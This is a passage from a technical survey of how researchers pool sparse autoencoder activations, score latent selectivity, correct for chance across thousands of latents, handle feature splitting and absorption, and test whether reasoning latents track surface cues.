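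In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) sum each latent's activations over a text and set the result to 1 if the sum exceeds 1, and to 0 otherwise. They also describe this as recording whether a latent was active above zero, which is a different rule. Under their formula, a latent with one activation of 0.9 counts as inactive, while a latent with eleven activations of 0.1 counts as active. Because the threshold is above zero, the result still depends on repetition and text length.

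Rarely active latents cause problems under any threshold if there are few texts. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) selects latents by how much more often they are active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text. Some latents were never active on its 99 reference prompts, so its statistics on which latents activate together were unreliable. A latent that is active on 1% of relevant texts has a 37% chance of being inactive on all 99 texts in a random sample, so a firing rate of zero in a set that small doesn't show that the latent is unrelated to the concept.

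Keeping the activation's strength avoids the threshold, but a latent's scale can then affect its ranking. Kantamneni and colleagues rank latents by the absolute difference between their mean activations in the two classes, which favours latents with large activations. Suppose latent A activates at 40 on 10% of the concept texts, latent B activates at 2 on all of them, and both are zero on all other texts. The mean differences are 4 and 2, so A ranks higher even though it is inactive on 90% of the concept texts.

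If the maxima of A and B over a large corpus are 40 and 2, dividing each latent's activations by its own maximum changes the differences to 0.1 and 1, so B ranks higher. This scaling doesn't change how a single latent ranks the texts, because the divisor is the same for every text. It also doesn't change scores that don't depend on scale, such as Cohen's d. However, a single outlier can set a latent's maximum and shrink all its other scaled values. A high percentile of the latent's positive activations would be a more stable divisor.

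A latent's activations can also be divided by their maximum within each text. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reconstructs a procedure behind label scores on Neuronpedia that marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the highest in its passage. It would mark the 6 in text 1 and all seven 2s in text 2. Any passage with some activation gets at least one mark, however weak the activation. The marks are useful for finding where a latent peaks within a passage, but they can't show whether it responded more strongly to one passage than to another.

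### Special tokens and the start of the text

A model's input usually contains tokens that aren't part of the text. Many models use a beginning-of-sequence token, and chat models use template markers around each turn. If a latent has an activation of 10 on one of these tokens, its maximum will be 10 for both text 1 and text 2, so the maximum no longer distinguishes them. Template tokens on which the latent is inactive lower its mean. Adding twelve of them to text 2 lowers the mean from 1.75 to 0.7, and the effect is strongest for short texts.

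The usual remedy is to run the model on the complete input and leave the special tokens out of the pooling, because deleting them from the input would change the activations on the remaining tokens. Excluding them isn't always right, since a chat model may use the markers after a request to prepare its answer. A researcher looking for latents related to refusal might want to examine the activations on those tokens separately. For a chat prompt, the "last token" summary normally uses a template token, not the user's final word.

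The beginning-of-sequence token needs the most care. Language models tend to have very large activations at the first position, whichever token is there. If the autoencoder was trained on texts with a beginning-of-sequence token and a researcher leaves that token out, the first real word takes the first position and gets extreme activations.

Chen measured this on GPT-2 small, using an autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 8. Without the beginning-of-sequence token, the activation vector at the first real token was 29.4 times as long as the median vector at the other positions. In the median passage, 84% of the total latent activation fell on that first token. Chen also compared the recomputed activations with the values stored on Neuronpedia for the same passages. The median correlation per latent was 0.978 with the beginning-of-sequence token and 0.082 without it.

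Dropping the first position from the run without the beginning-of-sequence token brought the correlation back to 0.985, so almost all of the discrepancy came from that position. But any maximum, mean or sum that includes it would mostly reflect the first word of each text. If many concept texts begin with "I" and many contrast texts with "The", the selection could pick latents that reflect that difference. When the beginning-of-sequence token is present, the extreme activation falls on the token itself, which is a good reason to keep the token in the input but exclude it from the pooling. These figures come from one small model, so the size of the effect may differ in others. Comparing a few activations with Neuronpedia's values is a quick way to detect the problem.

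### How the choices compare in practice

Gallifant and colleagues compared several ways of summarising latents for text classification. They used Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope autoencoders that have about 100 active latents per token, and trained a logistic regression on the summaries for tasks such as detecting toxic messages and jailbreak attempts. They either summed each latent's activations over the text or kept only the 20 or 50 strongest latents at each token before summing. They call the second method "max pooling", although it does not take each latent's maximum over tokens.

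Summing every latent's activations over the text and then applying the threshold of 1 did about as well as the best version that used only the strongest latents, which was slightly ahead in some settings. Gallifant and colleagues made the thresholded sum their default because it is simpler. The thresholded sum also beat a word-frequency classifier and a classifier trained on the model's activation at the last token.

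The comparison with the last-token classifier is uneven because the latents came from the whole text. Even so, the latents' lead is small in the detailed results for multilingual toxicity. For Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.794 with latents and 0.792 with the model's activations. At layer 9, the latents scored lower, at 0.759 against 0.772.

Kantamneni and colleagues provide further evidence that pooling, rather than the autoencoder, accounts for much of such a lead. They tested latents on 113 classification datasets. When they used only the last token, adding latent-based classifiers to a set of standard methods slightly reduced average performance. Latents pooled over several tokens looked more promising at first, but simple methods without an autoencoder could match them.

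The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that the advantage of pooled latents shrank when the competing classifier could use attention pooling, a learned weighted average over tokens. It also cautions against attributing the whole disagreement between the two studies to pooling, because they also differ in latent selection, classifiers and baselines. It calls for a study that varies pooling while keeping the model, layer and data split fixed.

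Classification results are also only indirect evidence about selecting single latents, since a classifier with thousands of latents can make up for a summary that suits some of them badly. Karne compared summaries on a task closer to selection, finding which latents are active on the same content in different languages. Karne measured the overlap between two texts as the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on either. With activations from the last token of each sentence in Gemma 3 27B, an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Mean pooling kept the main comparisons in the same order, but only the last token separated each of them cleanly from its baseline. The last token therefore worked best for the meaning of a whole sentence, but it may not be the best choice for a concept that appears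 in one word.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) shows how much the choice of summary can change a latent's measured performance. The researchers kept the same selected latents and changed only how documents were scored. They pooled each latent's activations within chunks of 128 tokens, took the highest chunk score for the document, and reset the cutoff so that at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents passed. For a latent selected for backtracking, in which a text abandons one line of reasoning for another, the detection rate for genuine cases fell by 31 percentage points, while the rate of correctly rejecting documents that contained only the verbal cues rose by 24 points. For the latent selected for relations in time, neither rate changed by more than five points.

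The experiment changed the pooling and the cutoff together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed, but it does show why a detection rate should be reported with both. Once the activations are available, several summaries take almost no extra compute, and differences in how they rank latents are informative. A latent that ranks high under the maximum but low under the mean probably responds to isolated tokens, and reading the tokens where it peaks will show whether they express the concept.

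## Scoring selectivity and allowing for chance

Once the activations are pooled, a researcher ranks the latents by a selectivity score. The choice of score matters because a latent can be selective in more than one way. It may activate on nearly all the concept texts and some others, or on only some of the concept texts and nothing else. With many thousands of latents, the highest score will look impressive by chance even if none of them has anything to do with the concept.

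### Counting the texts on which a latent is active

The simplest scores ignore how strongly a latent activates. In an invented example with 100 texts in each set, latent P is active on 90 concept texts and 10 contrast texts, and latent Q is active on 40 concept texts and no contrast texts. In the table, $p$ and $q$ are a latent's firing rates on the concept set and the contrast set, respectively.

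| Score | Formula | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in firing rates | $p-q$ | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Ratio of firing rates | $p/q$ | 9 | undefined |
| Recall | $p$ | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Precision, with sets of equal size | $p/(p+q)$ | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| F1 | $2p/(1+p+q)$ | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| AUROC, treating the latent as on or off | $(1+p-q)/2$ | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Recall is the share of concept texts on which the latent is active. Precision is the share of the latent's active texts that contain the concept. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. P scores higher than Q on the difference in firing rates (Ferrando and colleagues' separation score), recall, F1 and AUROC, because covering most of the concept set raises all four. Q has higher precision.

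The ratio favours rarely active latents. A latent that is active on 2% of concept texts and 0.1% of contrast texts has a ratio of 20, more than twice P's, although it misses almost the whole concept set. If a latent is never active on the contrast set, the ratio is undefined. A common fix is to add one to each count. This gives P a ratio of 8.3 and Q a ratio of 41, while a latent active on five concept texts and no contrast texts gets only 6.

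A ratio can also be finite and still mean very little. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers trained TopK autoencoders on two small Pythia language models and looked for the token most closely associated with each latent. They divided the token's share of the latent's active positions by its share of all positions, a ratio they call enrichment. Suppose a token occurs $k$ times in a corpus of $N$ positions, and a latent is active at all $k$ of them and at $F$ positions in total. The ratio is then

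$$\frac{k/F}{k/N} = \frac{N}{F}$$

The number of occurrences cancels out of the score, so a latent that happens to cover all three occurrences of a rare word scores as high as an equally active latent that covers hundreds of occurrences of a common one. The twelve latents that scored as most selective in an early run had top tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times. The researchers then required at least 60 occurrences of a token before scoring a latent on it.

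### When the concept is rare

The precision in the table applies when half of all texts contain the concept. Suppose instead that the concept occurs in 1 text in 1,000, and that the contrast texts are representative of the others. A million texts would include 1,000 with the concept, and P would be active on 900 of those. It would also be active on 10% of the remaining 999,000, which is 99,900 texts. P's precision would therefore be 900 out of 100,800, or about 0.9%, although its recall, its AUROC and its difference in firing rates would be unchanged.

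Q seems to avoid this problem, but 100 contrast texts are too few to show this. A latent that is active on 3% of ordinary texts has about a 5% chance of being inactive on all 100 random ones. If Q's true rate were 3%, its precision would be about 1.3%, hardly better than P's. For half of the texts on which Q is active to contain the concept, Q could be active on only about one in 2,500 texts without the concept. To establish this with 95% confidence, Q would have to be inactive on all of roughly 7,500 random texts without the concept.

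How much this low precision matters depends on how the latent is used. A monitor that flagged every text on which P is active would be wrong 99 times out of 100. Raising the activation cutoff would help if P activates only weakly on the contrast texts. Low precision is also one reason a label can omit a concept on which the latent scores high, since nearly all of P's active texts in an ordinary corpus would be unrelated to the concept.

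### Using the strength of the activations

Scores based on strength start from a latent's mean pooled activation. The mean on the concept set alone is a poor measure of selectivity, because some latents are strongly active on almost everything. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) listed the 80 latents with the highest mean activation for each of four parts of speech. In an autoencoder with 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, about 18% of the latents in the combined lists were on all four lists. The null-control researchers found something similar when they ranked latents by how often each was active. The top token of every leading latent was "the".

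Subtracting the contrast-set mean removes latents that are equally active on both sets. But the difference in means still favours latents with large activations, and a mean can hide how poorly a latent separates individual cases. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found a latent in their neutrino model whose mean activation rose almost steadily with event brightness, with a trend score of 0.92 out of 1. Across single events, the rank correlation between activation and brightness was only 0.05.

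Cohen's $d$ deals with both problems by dividing the difference in means by the latent's typical variation within each set:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_C - \bar a_N}{s}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{(n_C-1)s_C^2 + (n_N-1)s_N^2}{n_C+n_N-2}$$

Here $C$ is the concept set, $N$ is the contrast set, $\bar a$ is the mean pooled activation, $s_C$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations, and $n_C$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of texts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses this score to select the top 100 latents and gets similar results with AUROC and with the ratio of firing rates.

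A latent that activates at 40 on 10% of the concept texts and nowhere else has a $d$ of about 0.47. Suppose a second latent has activations spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5 on the concept texts and doesn't activate on the contrast texts. Its difference in means is half as large, but its $d$ is almost 10. So $d$ is higher for latents that respond consistently, and lower for a latent that detects one form of a varied concept. It is also sensitive to outliers. If one of 100 concept texts had an activation of 60, the second latent's $d$ would drop to about 0.6, even though the latent still separated the two sets perfectly.

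Some researchers score a latent by the correlation between its activation and a 0/1 label for the concept. With sets of equal size, this correlation is close to $d/\sqrt{d^2+4}$, which increases with $d$, so the two scores rank latents in practically the same order.

AUROC uses only the order of the activations, so neither the latent's scale nor a single outlier has much effect on it. In the last example, AUROC would stay at 1 despite the outlier. If P always fires more strongly on concept texts than on contrast texts, its AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.945, and in the opposite case it falls to 0.855. Q's AUROC stays at 0.70 however strongly Q fires, because 60 concept texts are tied with all 100 contrast texts at zero and each tie counts as half. AUROC therefore ranks sparse but precise latents low. This can be a serious drawback with sparse autoencoders, because the researcher may want a latent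 that covers one part of a concept.

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, compare shares of the total activation. They worked with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, and wanted to find latents for an object or an artistic style so that they could remove it. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score of latent $i$ is

$$\frac{\mu_i^C}{\sum_j \mu_j^C} - \frac{\mu_i^N}{\sum_j \mu_j^N}$$

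where $\mu_i$ is the latent's mean activation over the set and the sums run over all latents. Stable Diffusion builds an image in many steps, and the score takes a separate value at each step. Most latents scored close to zero. Cywiński and Deja kept those above a percentile that they tuned for the concept.

They explain the division as a way to stop latents that respond to many concepts from dominating, but every latent in a set is divided by the same total, so it is mainly the subtraction that removes such latents. The division corrects for a difference in overall activation between the sets. Suppose the activations of all latents together average 100 on the concept set and 80 on the contrast set. A latent with means of 5 and 4 has a 5% share of both totals, so it scores zero, although its difference in means is 1. A latent with a mean of 4 on both sets gets a slightly negative score, because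 its share is 4% on the concept set and 5% on the contrast set. If the two totals are equal, the score ranks latents exactly as the difference in means does, and it favours large activations just as much.

Two latents can also have the same mean on both sets but very different distributions. Fereidouni and colleagues compare distributions with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 if a latent's activations have the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. For parts of speech, the distance averaged 0.54 in the autoencoder with 16,000 latents, 0.60 in one with 65,000, and 0.34 for the model's own neurons. The distance has no direction, so a latent that is less active on the concept can also score high. Fereidouni and colleagues also assign a value of 1 whenever all of a latent's activations come from one concept, so a latent that was active only once would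 get a perfect score. Part of the rise in the larger autoencoder may therefore come from its latents being active less often.

### The best of thousands

Suppose that a researcher has 50 texts in each set and an autoencoder with 16,384 latents, and that all of these are null latents, meaning that their activations are unrelated to the concept. The estimate of $d$ for each latent varies around zero with a standard error of about

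$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50}+\tfrac{1}{50}} = 0.2$$

The highest of 16,384 independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about four standard errors above the mean. The best null latent would therefore have a $d$ of about 0.8, the usual threshold for a "large" effect. A researcher who kept the top 100 would have 100 null latents, all with a $d$ of about 0.5 or more, a "medium" effect by the same convention.

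More texts help, but slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. With 1,000 texts in each set, the best null latent would still reach about 0.18. The calculation is also simplified, since many real latents activate together, which reduces the effective number of draws, and some aren't active on any of the texts.

Rarely active latents can also look selective by chance. If a null latent is active on exactly five of the 100 texts, there is a 2.8% chance that all five are in the concept set. Out of 1,000 such latents, about 28 would have a precision of 1 and an undefined ratio. Their difference in firing rates would be only 0.1, so ranking by that difference is less likely to put them at the top.

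### Scoring the winners on new texts

The most direct remedy is to select latents on some of the texts and score them again on the rest. A null latent that reached a $d$ of 0.8 by luck has an expected score of zero on new texts. Latents with a real effect usually score lower on the new texts too, because luck tends to have raised the scores at the top of a ranking.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues divided their million neutrino events into five parts before starting. They trained the autoencoder on 75% of the events, checked its reconstructions on another 10%, searched for latents on 7%, tested the candidates on 6% and kept the last 2% for interventions. They fixed all the thresholds in advance. If a researcher uses the test texts to choose between the maximum and the mean, or to adjust a cutoff, the test score is again biased upward.

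The p-values still need some correction for multiple comparisons after this step. A p-value is the probability that a null latent would score at least as high as the latent being tested, so if a researcher tests 100 candidates on new texts and accepts every p-value below 0.05, about five out of 100 null latents will pass. The correction now has to cover only 100 comparisons instead of 16,384.

The new texts must also be independent of the old ones. In the null-control experiments, each part of the data came from different Wikipedia articles. The researchers selected 600 latents on one part but could not test 191 of them on another, because the associated token was missing or too rare there. For 118 of the 191, the token was "send" from the name "Townsend". It occurred 140 times in the selection data, well above the minimum of 60, but always in the same article. If the researchers had sampled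 passages at random, the selection and test data would probably both have included parts of that article, and the latents might have passed.

A latent may depend on luck in the training of the autoencoder, which testing on new texts can't detect. To check for this, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained four autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. A counterpart of their "bright-clean" latent appeared in all four and passed the tests in three. Their latent for events with many low-quality pulses passed only in the autoencoder where they had found it, although latents with a similar response appeared in the others.

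### Permutation tests and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

A permutation test estimates how high the scores would go by chance with the actual latents and texts. The researcher shuffles the concept and contrast labels among the texts, recomputes every latent's score, records the highest, and repeats this 1,000 times. If no latent were related to the concept, there would be about a 5% chance that any of them scored above the 95th percentile of these recorded scores.

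Shuffling the labels preserves the correlations between latents and doesn't require their activations to follow a normal distribution, but it assumes that the labels could have been assigned to the texts in any order. With minimal pairs, the researcher should therefore swap labels only within each pair, and passages from the same document should share a label in every shuffle. The score should also be on a comparable scale for all latents, because with the difference in means, the latents with the largest activations would set the threshold for all the others.

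In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) used such a test on the neurons of TabPFN, a model for tabular data, with hospital diagnoses as concepts. With 4,608 neurons and up to 660 diagnostic codes, there were up to about three million pairs. One of their two scores measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about a diagnosis. The other divides that amount by the neuron's total over all the diagnoses. They used the highest value from every shuffle to correct each score for the number of pairs tested, then corrected again for using two scores. Less than 1% of the neurons were significantly associated with specific concepts on both scores.

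Controlling the chance of even one false discovery is strict, and a researcher who wants a list of candidates may accept a few. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of null latents on the list. It sorts the p-values of all $m$ latents from smallest to largest and, for a target of 10%, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le 0.1\,\frac{k}{m}$$

The procedure then selects the $k$ latents with the smallest p-values. Suppose 300 of 16,384 latents have a p-value below 0.00183. If all the latents were null, about 30 would have p-values that low, which is 10% of 300, so the procedure accepts the list. The Bonferroni correction, which divides a 5% error rate by the number of latents, would require a p-value below 0.000003.

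The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. Tests on latents from a TopK autoencoder may not meet this condition, because only a limited number of latents can be active at once and one can displace another. A version that holds under any dependence between tests would be about ten times stricter for 16,384 latents.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure separately in each of eleven tasks, using p-values from an importance measure that accounts for correlations between latents. In a task about the languages people speak in different countries, 39 latents remained after the procedure. Their main finding is that such scores generally can't determine what an intervention on a latent will do.

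With few texts, no correction can confirm a rarely active latent. If a latent is active on 5 of 100 texts, all in the concept set, an exact test on the counts gives a p-value of 0.028. To meet the Bonferroni threshold, it would have to be active on at least 17 texts, all in the concept set. With very large sets, tiny differences become significant. With 10,000 texts in each set, a $d$ of 0.1 is about seven standard errors from zero, yet a latent with that $d$ hardly separates the two sets. A small p-value also doesn't show whether the latent responds to the concept or to some other difference between the sets.

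Another check is to apply the same scoring to candidates known to be meaningless. The null-control researchers tested four kinds in each of four model layers: a random direction, a real latent's decoder direction with its entries shuffled, the same direction with noise added, and a latent that was almost never active. None of the 16 had an enrichment above 1.2, and the threshold for acceptance was 4. The researchers acknowledge that this was an easy test, since the original latents, before shuffling or adding noise, scored between 137 and 187. In an earlier run with a different definition of the concept, one of the noisy directions scored 69 and passed.

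### Knockoffs

The procedures so far test each latent separately. Knockoffs test whether a latent still helps predict the concept once all the other latents are available. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to the sentiment of 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using latents from layer 3 of Pythia-70M.

For every latent, the method generates an artificial copy. The copies have the same correlations with each other and with the other latents as the originals do, but no connection to the labels beyond what the originals already contain. Enkhbayar then trained a single classifier on the originals and copies together, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and computed for each latent

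$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight of the original and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight of its copy. If the latent adds nothing, the classifier has no reason to prefer one over the other, and $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with $W_j$ below $-t$ is therefore an estimate of how many useless latents have $W_j$ above $t$. The method selects all latents above the smallest $t$ for which

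$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

Enkhbayar tested 512 latents and selected 129 at a threshold of 0.158. The fraction is below 0.1 only if at most 11 latents had a $W_j$ of $-0.158$ or lower.

The guarantee depends on knowing how the latents are distributed, because the copies have to match that distribution. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution, but a latent that is zero on most texts and positive on a few isn't normally distributed, and one of the highest-ranked latents was active on only 5% of the sentences. If this mismatch lets the classifier treat originals and copies differently, $W_j$ may no longer be symmetric for useless latents, and the true error rate could be higher than 10%.

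The estimation also needs more texts than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest mean activation out of 32,768. This step doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't bias the test. But it discards more than 98% of the latents, including most of the rarely active ones that might be specific to positive or negative reviews. Seven of the ten top-ranked latents were active on more than half of the inputs, so the result has limited relevance to a search for latents that represent a narrow concept.

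Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry real information about sentiment and that 75% are noise or spurious. But missing the threshold doesn't show that a latent is noise, because its effect may be small or a similar latent may already provide the same information. The 10% is also an average over many hypothetical repetitions, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 13 of these 129 latents are false. The published run used a single random seed, and its classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the sentences it was trained on. Generating new copies with other seeds would show how stable the selection is.

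### One latent or several

None of the scores for single latents can show how latents work together. P misses ten concept texts. Q could have the same individual scores whether it is active on all ten of those texts or only on texts where P is already active. In the first case, "P or Q" catches every concept text and still wrongly flags only ten others. In the second, adding Q changes nothing.

Sparse probing chooses latents as a group. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the concept from a model's internal activations, and a $k$-sparse probe uses at most $k$ neurons or latents. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) proposed several ways to choose them. In one, the researcher trains a probe on all the latents with a penalty that makes most weights zero, keeps the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and trains a new probe on those alone.

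A sparse probe tends to give more weight to a latent that adds information the others lack. When two latents are nearly identical, the penalty may keep one and drop the other, and small changes in the data can reverse the choice. A latent with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect, so researchers should put latents on a common scale before comparing their weights. Sparse probes are also not a substitute for scoring latents one at a time. Knauer and colleagues found that sparse probes missed the most selective neuron-diagnosis pairs, although this was in a model for tabular data.

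In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used sparse probes to study a concept whose correct labels are known, the first letter of a token. In an autoencoder on layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, they found two latents for the letter L, one active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that start with a capital. This is called feature splitting, where separate latents represent parts of a concept that one latent might have covered. The probe's F1 score rose sharply when it used two latents ($k=2$) instead of one ($k=1$).

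Splitting can make a ranking of single latents misleading. Suppose half of the concept texts have the lowercase form and half have the capital, and each form has a latent that is active on all of its texts and no others. Each latent has a difference in firing rates of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. A vaguer latent that is active on 75% of the concept texts and 10% of the contrast texts has a difference of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.81, so it ranks above both, although the two together would identify the concept texts perfectly. A researcher can find such pairs by reading the texts that a top latent misses and looking for latents active on those.

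Absorption is harder to detect. Chanin and colleagues found a latent at layer 3 that was active on most tokens starting with S and had an F1 of 0.81. But it was inactive on the token "short", even though the model could spell the word. Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its decoder direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as high, so it contributed roughly the same amount of that direction. When the researchers removed this component, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

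This happens because the autoencoder is trained to use few active latents. "Short" always starts with S, so an autoencoder with separate latents for "short" and "starts with S" would need both to be active whenever the word appears. If the latent for "short" also adds the "starts with S" direction, that latent alone gives an equally good reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one could occur only together with another, the latent for the more general feature became inactive wherever the specific one was present.

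An absorbed concept therefore has a main latent with unpredictable gaps, and the latents that cover those gaps score badly on their own. For example, the "short" latent is active on so few of the tokens starting with S that its difference in firing rates is close to zero. If the concept set doesn't include "short", the main latent's recall will look better than it is. Adding latents to a group can fill the gaps one at a time, but a researcher can't easily know when the group is complete.

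In Chanin and colleagues' tests of the Gemma Scope autoencoders, first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in autoencoders with few active latents per token, and low precision and high recall in those with many. None of the latents performed as well as a probe trained on the model's full activations.

One latent is enough to identify some concepts. In an early layer of the neutrino model, a single latent indicated how deep in the detector an event was, with an AUROC of 0.986. At the final layer, no latent passed the tests for depth, and information about event quality and brightness was spread across many more latents. Of the 1,024 latents, 194 became steadily less active as the share of low-quality pulses rose, and 135 became more active, but only a few separated the events well enough to pass individually. No single latent passed for the model's error in reconstructing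 a neutrino's direction, while a probe on the full activations reached an AUROC of 0.925.

Researchers removing concepts from image models face the same problem. *SAEmnesia* (2025) attributes part of the inefficiency of Cywiński and Deja's method to concepts being spread over several latents, and instead trains the autoencoder with concept labels so that each concept gets one latent. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, keep Cywiński and Deja's score but let the number of latents depend on the method they combine it with. They mark a part of an image as containing the concept if at least one selected latent is above its average activation. This rule works well for split concepts because each latent covers a different part of the concept, but every added latent also adds its own false positives.

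To decide how many latents to use, a researcher can plot the score of a sparse probe on new texts against $k$, with a probe on the full activations as the upper reference. If the score at $k=1$ is already close to the reference, one latent is enough. A sharp rise at $k=2$ or $k=3$ suggests that the concept is split across a few latents. If the score keeps rising slowly over dozens of latents, the concept may be absorbed or spread thinly, and calling any single latent "the latent for the concept" would be wrong. The new texts should be of a different kind from those used for selection, because a larger group of latents has more ways to fit the peculiarities of one dataset. This overfitting may be why combining latents helped Heindrich and colleagues only on SQuAD.

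## Testing whether a selected latent tracks the concept or a cue

A latent can pass every check against chance and still respond to a cue that often accompanies the concept, rather than to the concept itself. If angry messages often contain the word "unacceptable", a latent for that word will separate angry from calm messages, even on new texts. To find out whether the latent tracks anger or the word, a researcher needs to test it on calm messages that contain the word and angry messages that don't.

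Before they answer, models such as DeepSeek-R1 write long chains of thought full of words like "wait" and "alternatively", and several groups have looked for the latents behind this behaviour. *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), for example, ranks latents by how much their activations differ between two texts, then steers with a top-ranked one. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang, Chen and Sojoudi (2026) ran a large test of whether latents found by such comparisons track reasoning or only its typical wording.

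### The criteria and the candidates

Ma and colleagues call a latent a "genuine reasoning feature" only if it meets three criteria:

- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
- It does not become active on other text just because that text contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
- Its activation stays about the same when someone rewords a piece of reasoning without changing the logic.

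Their concept texts came from two datasets, one of 1,000 hard maths problems with written-out reasoning and one of questions on science, everyday decisions and philosophy. The contrast set was 1,000 passages from the Pile. They cut every text to 64 tokens, took each latent's maximum activation, and kept the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's $d$ as candidates.

The main experiments cover seven model layers, three each in Gemma 3 4B and 12B and one in a Llama 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. With two datasets per layer, that makes 14 configurations. Six more use Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and another two rank latents by AUROC or by the ratio of firing rates, for a total of 22.

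These choices affect which latents become candidates. The paper criticises studies that compare chains of thought with, for instance, direct answers to the same questions, but its own contrast set is general web text. A chain of thought differs from a Pile passage in topic, authorship and how often it uses "I", so latents for any of these can reach the top 100. The cut to 64 tokens also gave a latent for backtracking little chance to activate, because a chain of thought usually opens by restating the problem and announcing a plan, and second thoughts come later.

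The lists also depend heavily on the dataset. Across the six Gemma 3 layers, the top 100 from the maths problems and the top 100 from the general questions share only 11 to 32 latents. A latent for reasoning in general should be on both lists. Many candidates were also not very selective. Their average AUROC was 0.667 in the two configurations where the paper reports it, which is too low to describe them as "reliably active" on reasoning.

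### Token injection

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues inserted tokens into ordinary passages from the Pile. For each candidate, they chose from the single tokens, pairs and triples on which its mean activation was highest in the reasoning texts. Some variants put three single tokens at the start of the passage, scattered them through it or replaced random words with them. Others inserted two pairs, one triple, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them.

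They tried eight variants in all, each on 500 passages, and computed Cohen's $d$ between the latent's activations on passages with and without the inserted tokens. They classified the latent by the variant with the largest $d$. The last column of the table is the sum of the paper's counts for the 14 main configurations. A latent selected on both datasets counts twice.

| Class | Cohen's $d$ after injection | Significance | Candidates |
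|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | at least 0.8 | $p<0.01$ | 614 (44%) |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | $p<0.01$ | 167 (12%) |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | $p<0.05$ | 255 (18%) |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | | 364 (26%) |

The paper's headline range is that 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the configuration, fell into one of the three token-driven classes. This includes weak effects. With only medium and large effects, the range is 29% to 75%. The headline range also leaves out the other eight configurations, where the share runs from 43% to 96%. In Gemma 2 2B, only one or two candidates in 100 were fully token-driven, so strong dependence on single tokens is not a property of all models and autoencoders.

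Chance can explain little of the measured effects, even though each latent is classed by its best result out of eight. With 500 passages on each side, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06, so even the lowest threshold is more than three standard errors from zero. The chance that at least one of eight variants with no real effect would pass it is below 1%.

A more serious problem is that Ma and colleagues compared the altered passages with untouched ones, not with passages that had received random tokens. Any three out-of-place tokens disturb a text, and in the one configuration with results broken down by variant, putting the tokens at the very start was the most effective variant for 69.7% of the latents. Inserting another candidate's tokens in the same way would have shown how much of the effect comes from the particular tokens.

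The size of the effect also depends on whether it is measured by the mean or the median. In Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, the mean activation was 416.5 on the original Pile passages, 549.8 after injection and 558.3 on reasoning texts, so injection closes 94% of the gap. The corresponding medians were 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2, so injection closes only 36% of the gap between medians. A few very high activations probably raise the mean, while the typical injected passage still activates the latent much less than the typical reasoning text.

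A deeper objection is that it may be correct for a latent to activate on words that carry its concept. Three French words in an English passage should activate a latent for French. If a passage is scored by its maximum activation, one such word can raise its score, and it would be odd to conclude from this that the latent doesn't track French. Reasoning is different because "therefore" can appear without any inference, which is why Ma and colleagues count it as a cue. But injection shows only that the words are enough to activate the latent, not whether it would also respond to reasoning that avoids them.

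### Counterexamples written by a language model

The next test covers both directions. For each configuration, Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of the context-dependent latents and gave Gemini 3 Pro the tokens and passages that activated each one most. (Ma and Sojoudi had already worked on falsifying labels in a separate paper from 2025.) Gemini proposed what the latent might respond to and wrote two kinds of text:

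- False positives are texts without reasoning that contain the suspected pattern. One counted if the latent's activation exceeded half its highest value on the original reasoning samples.
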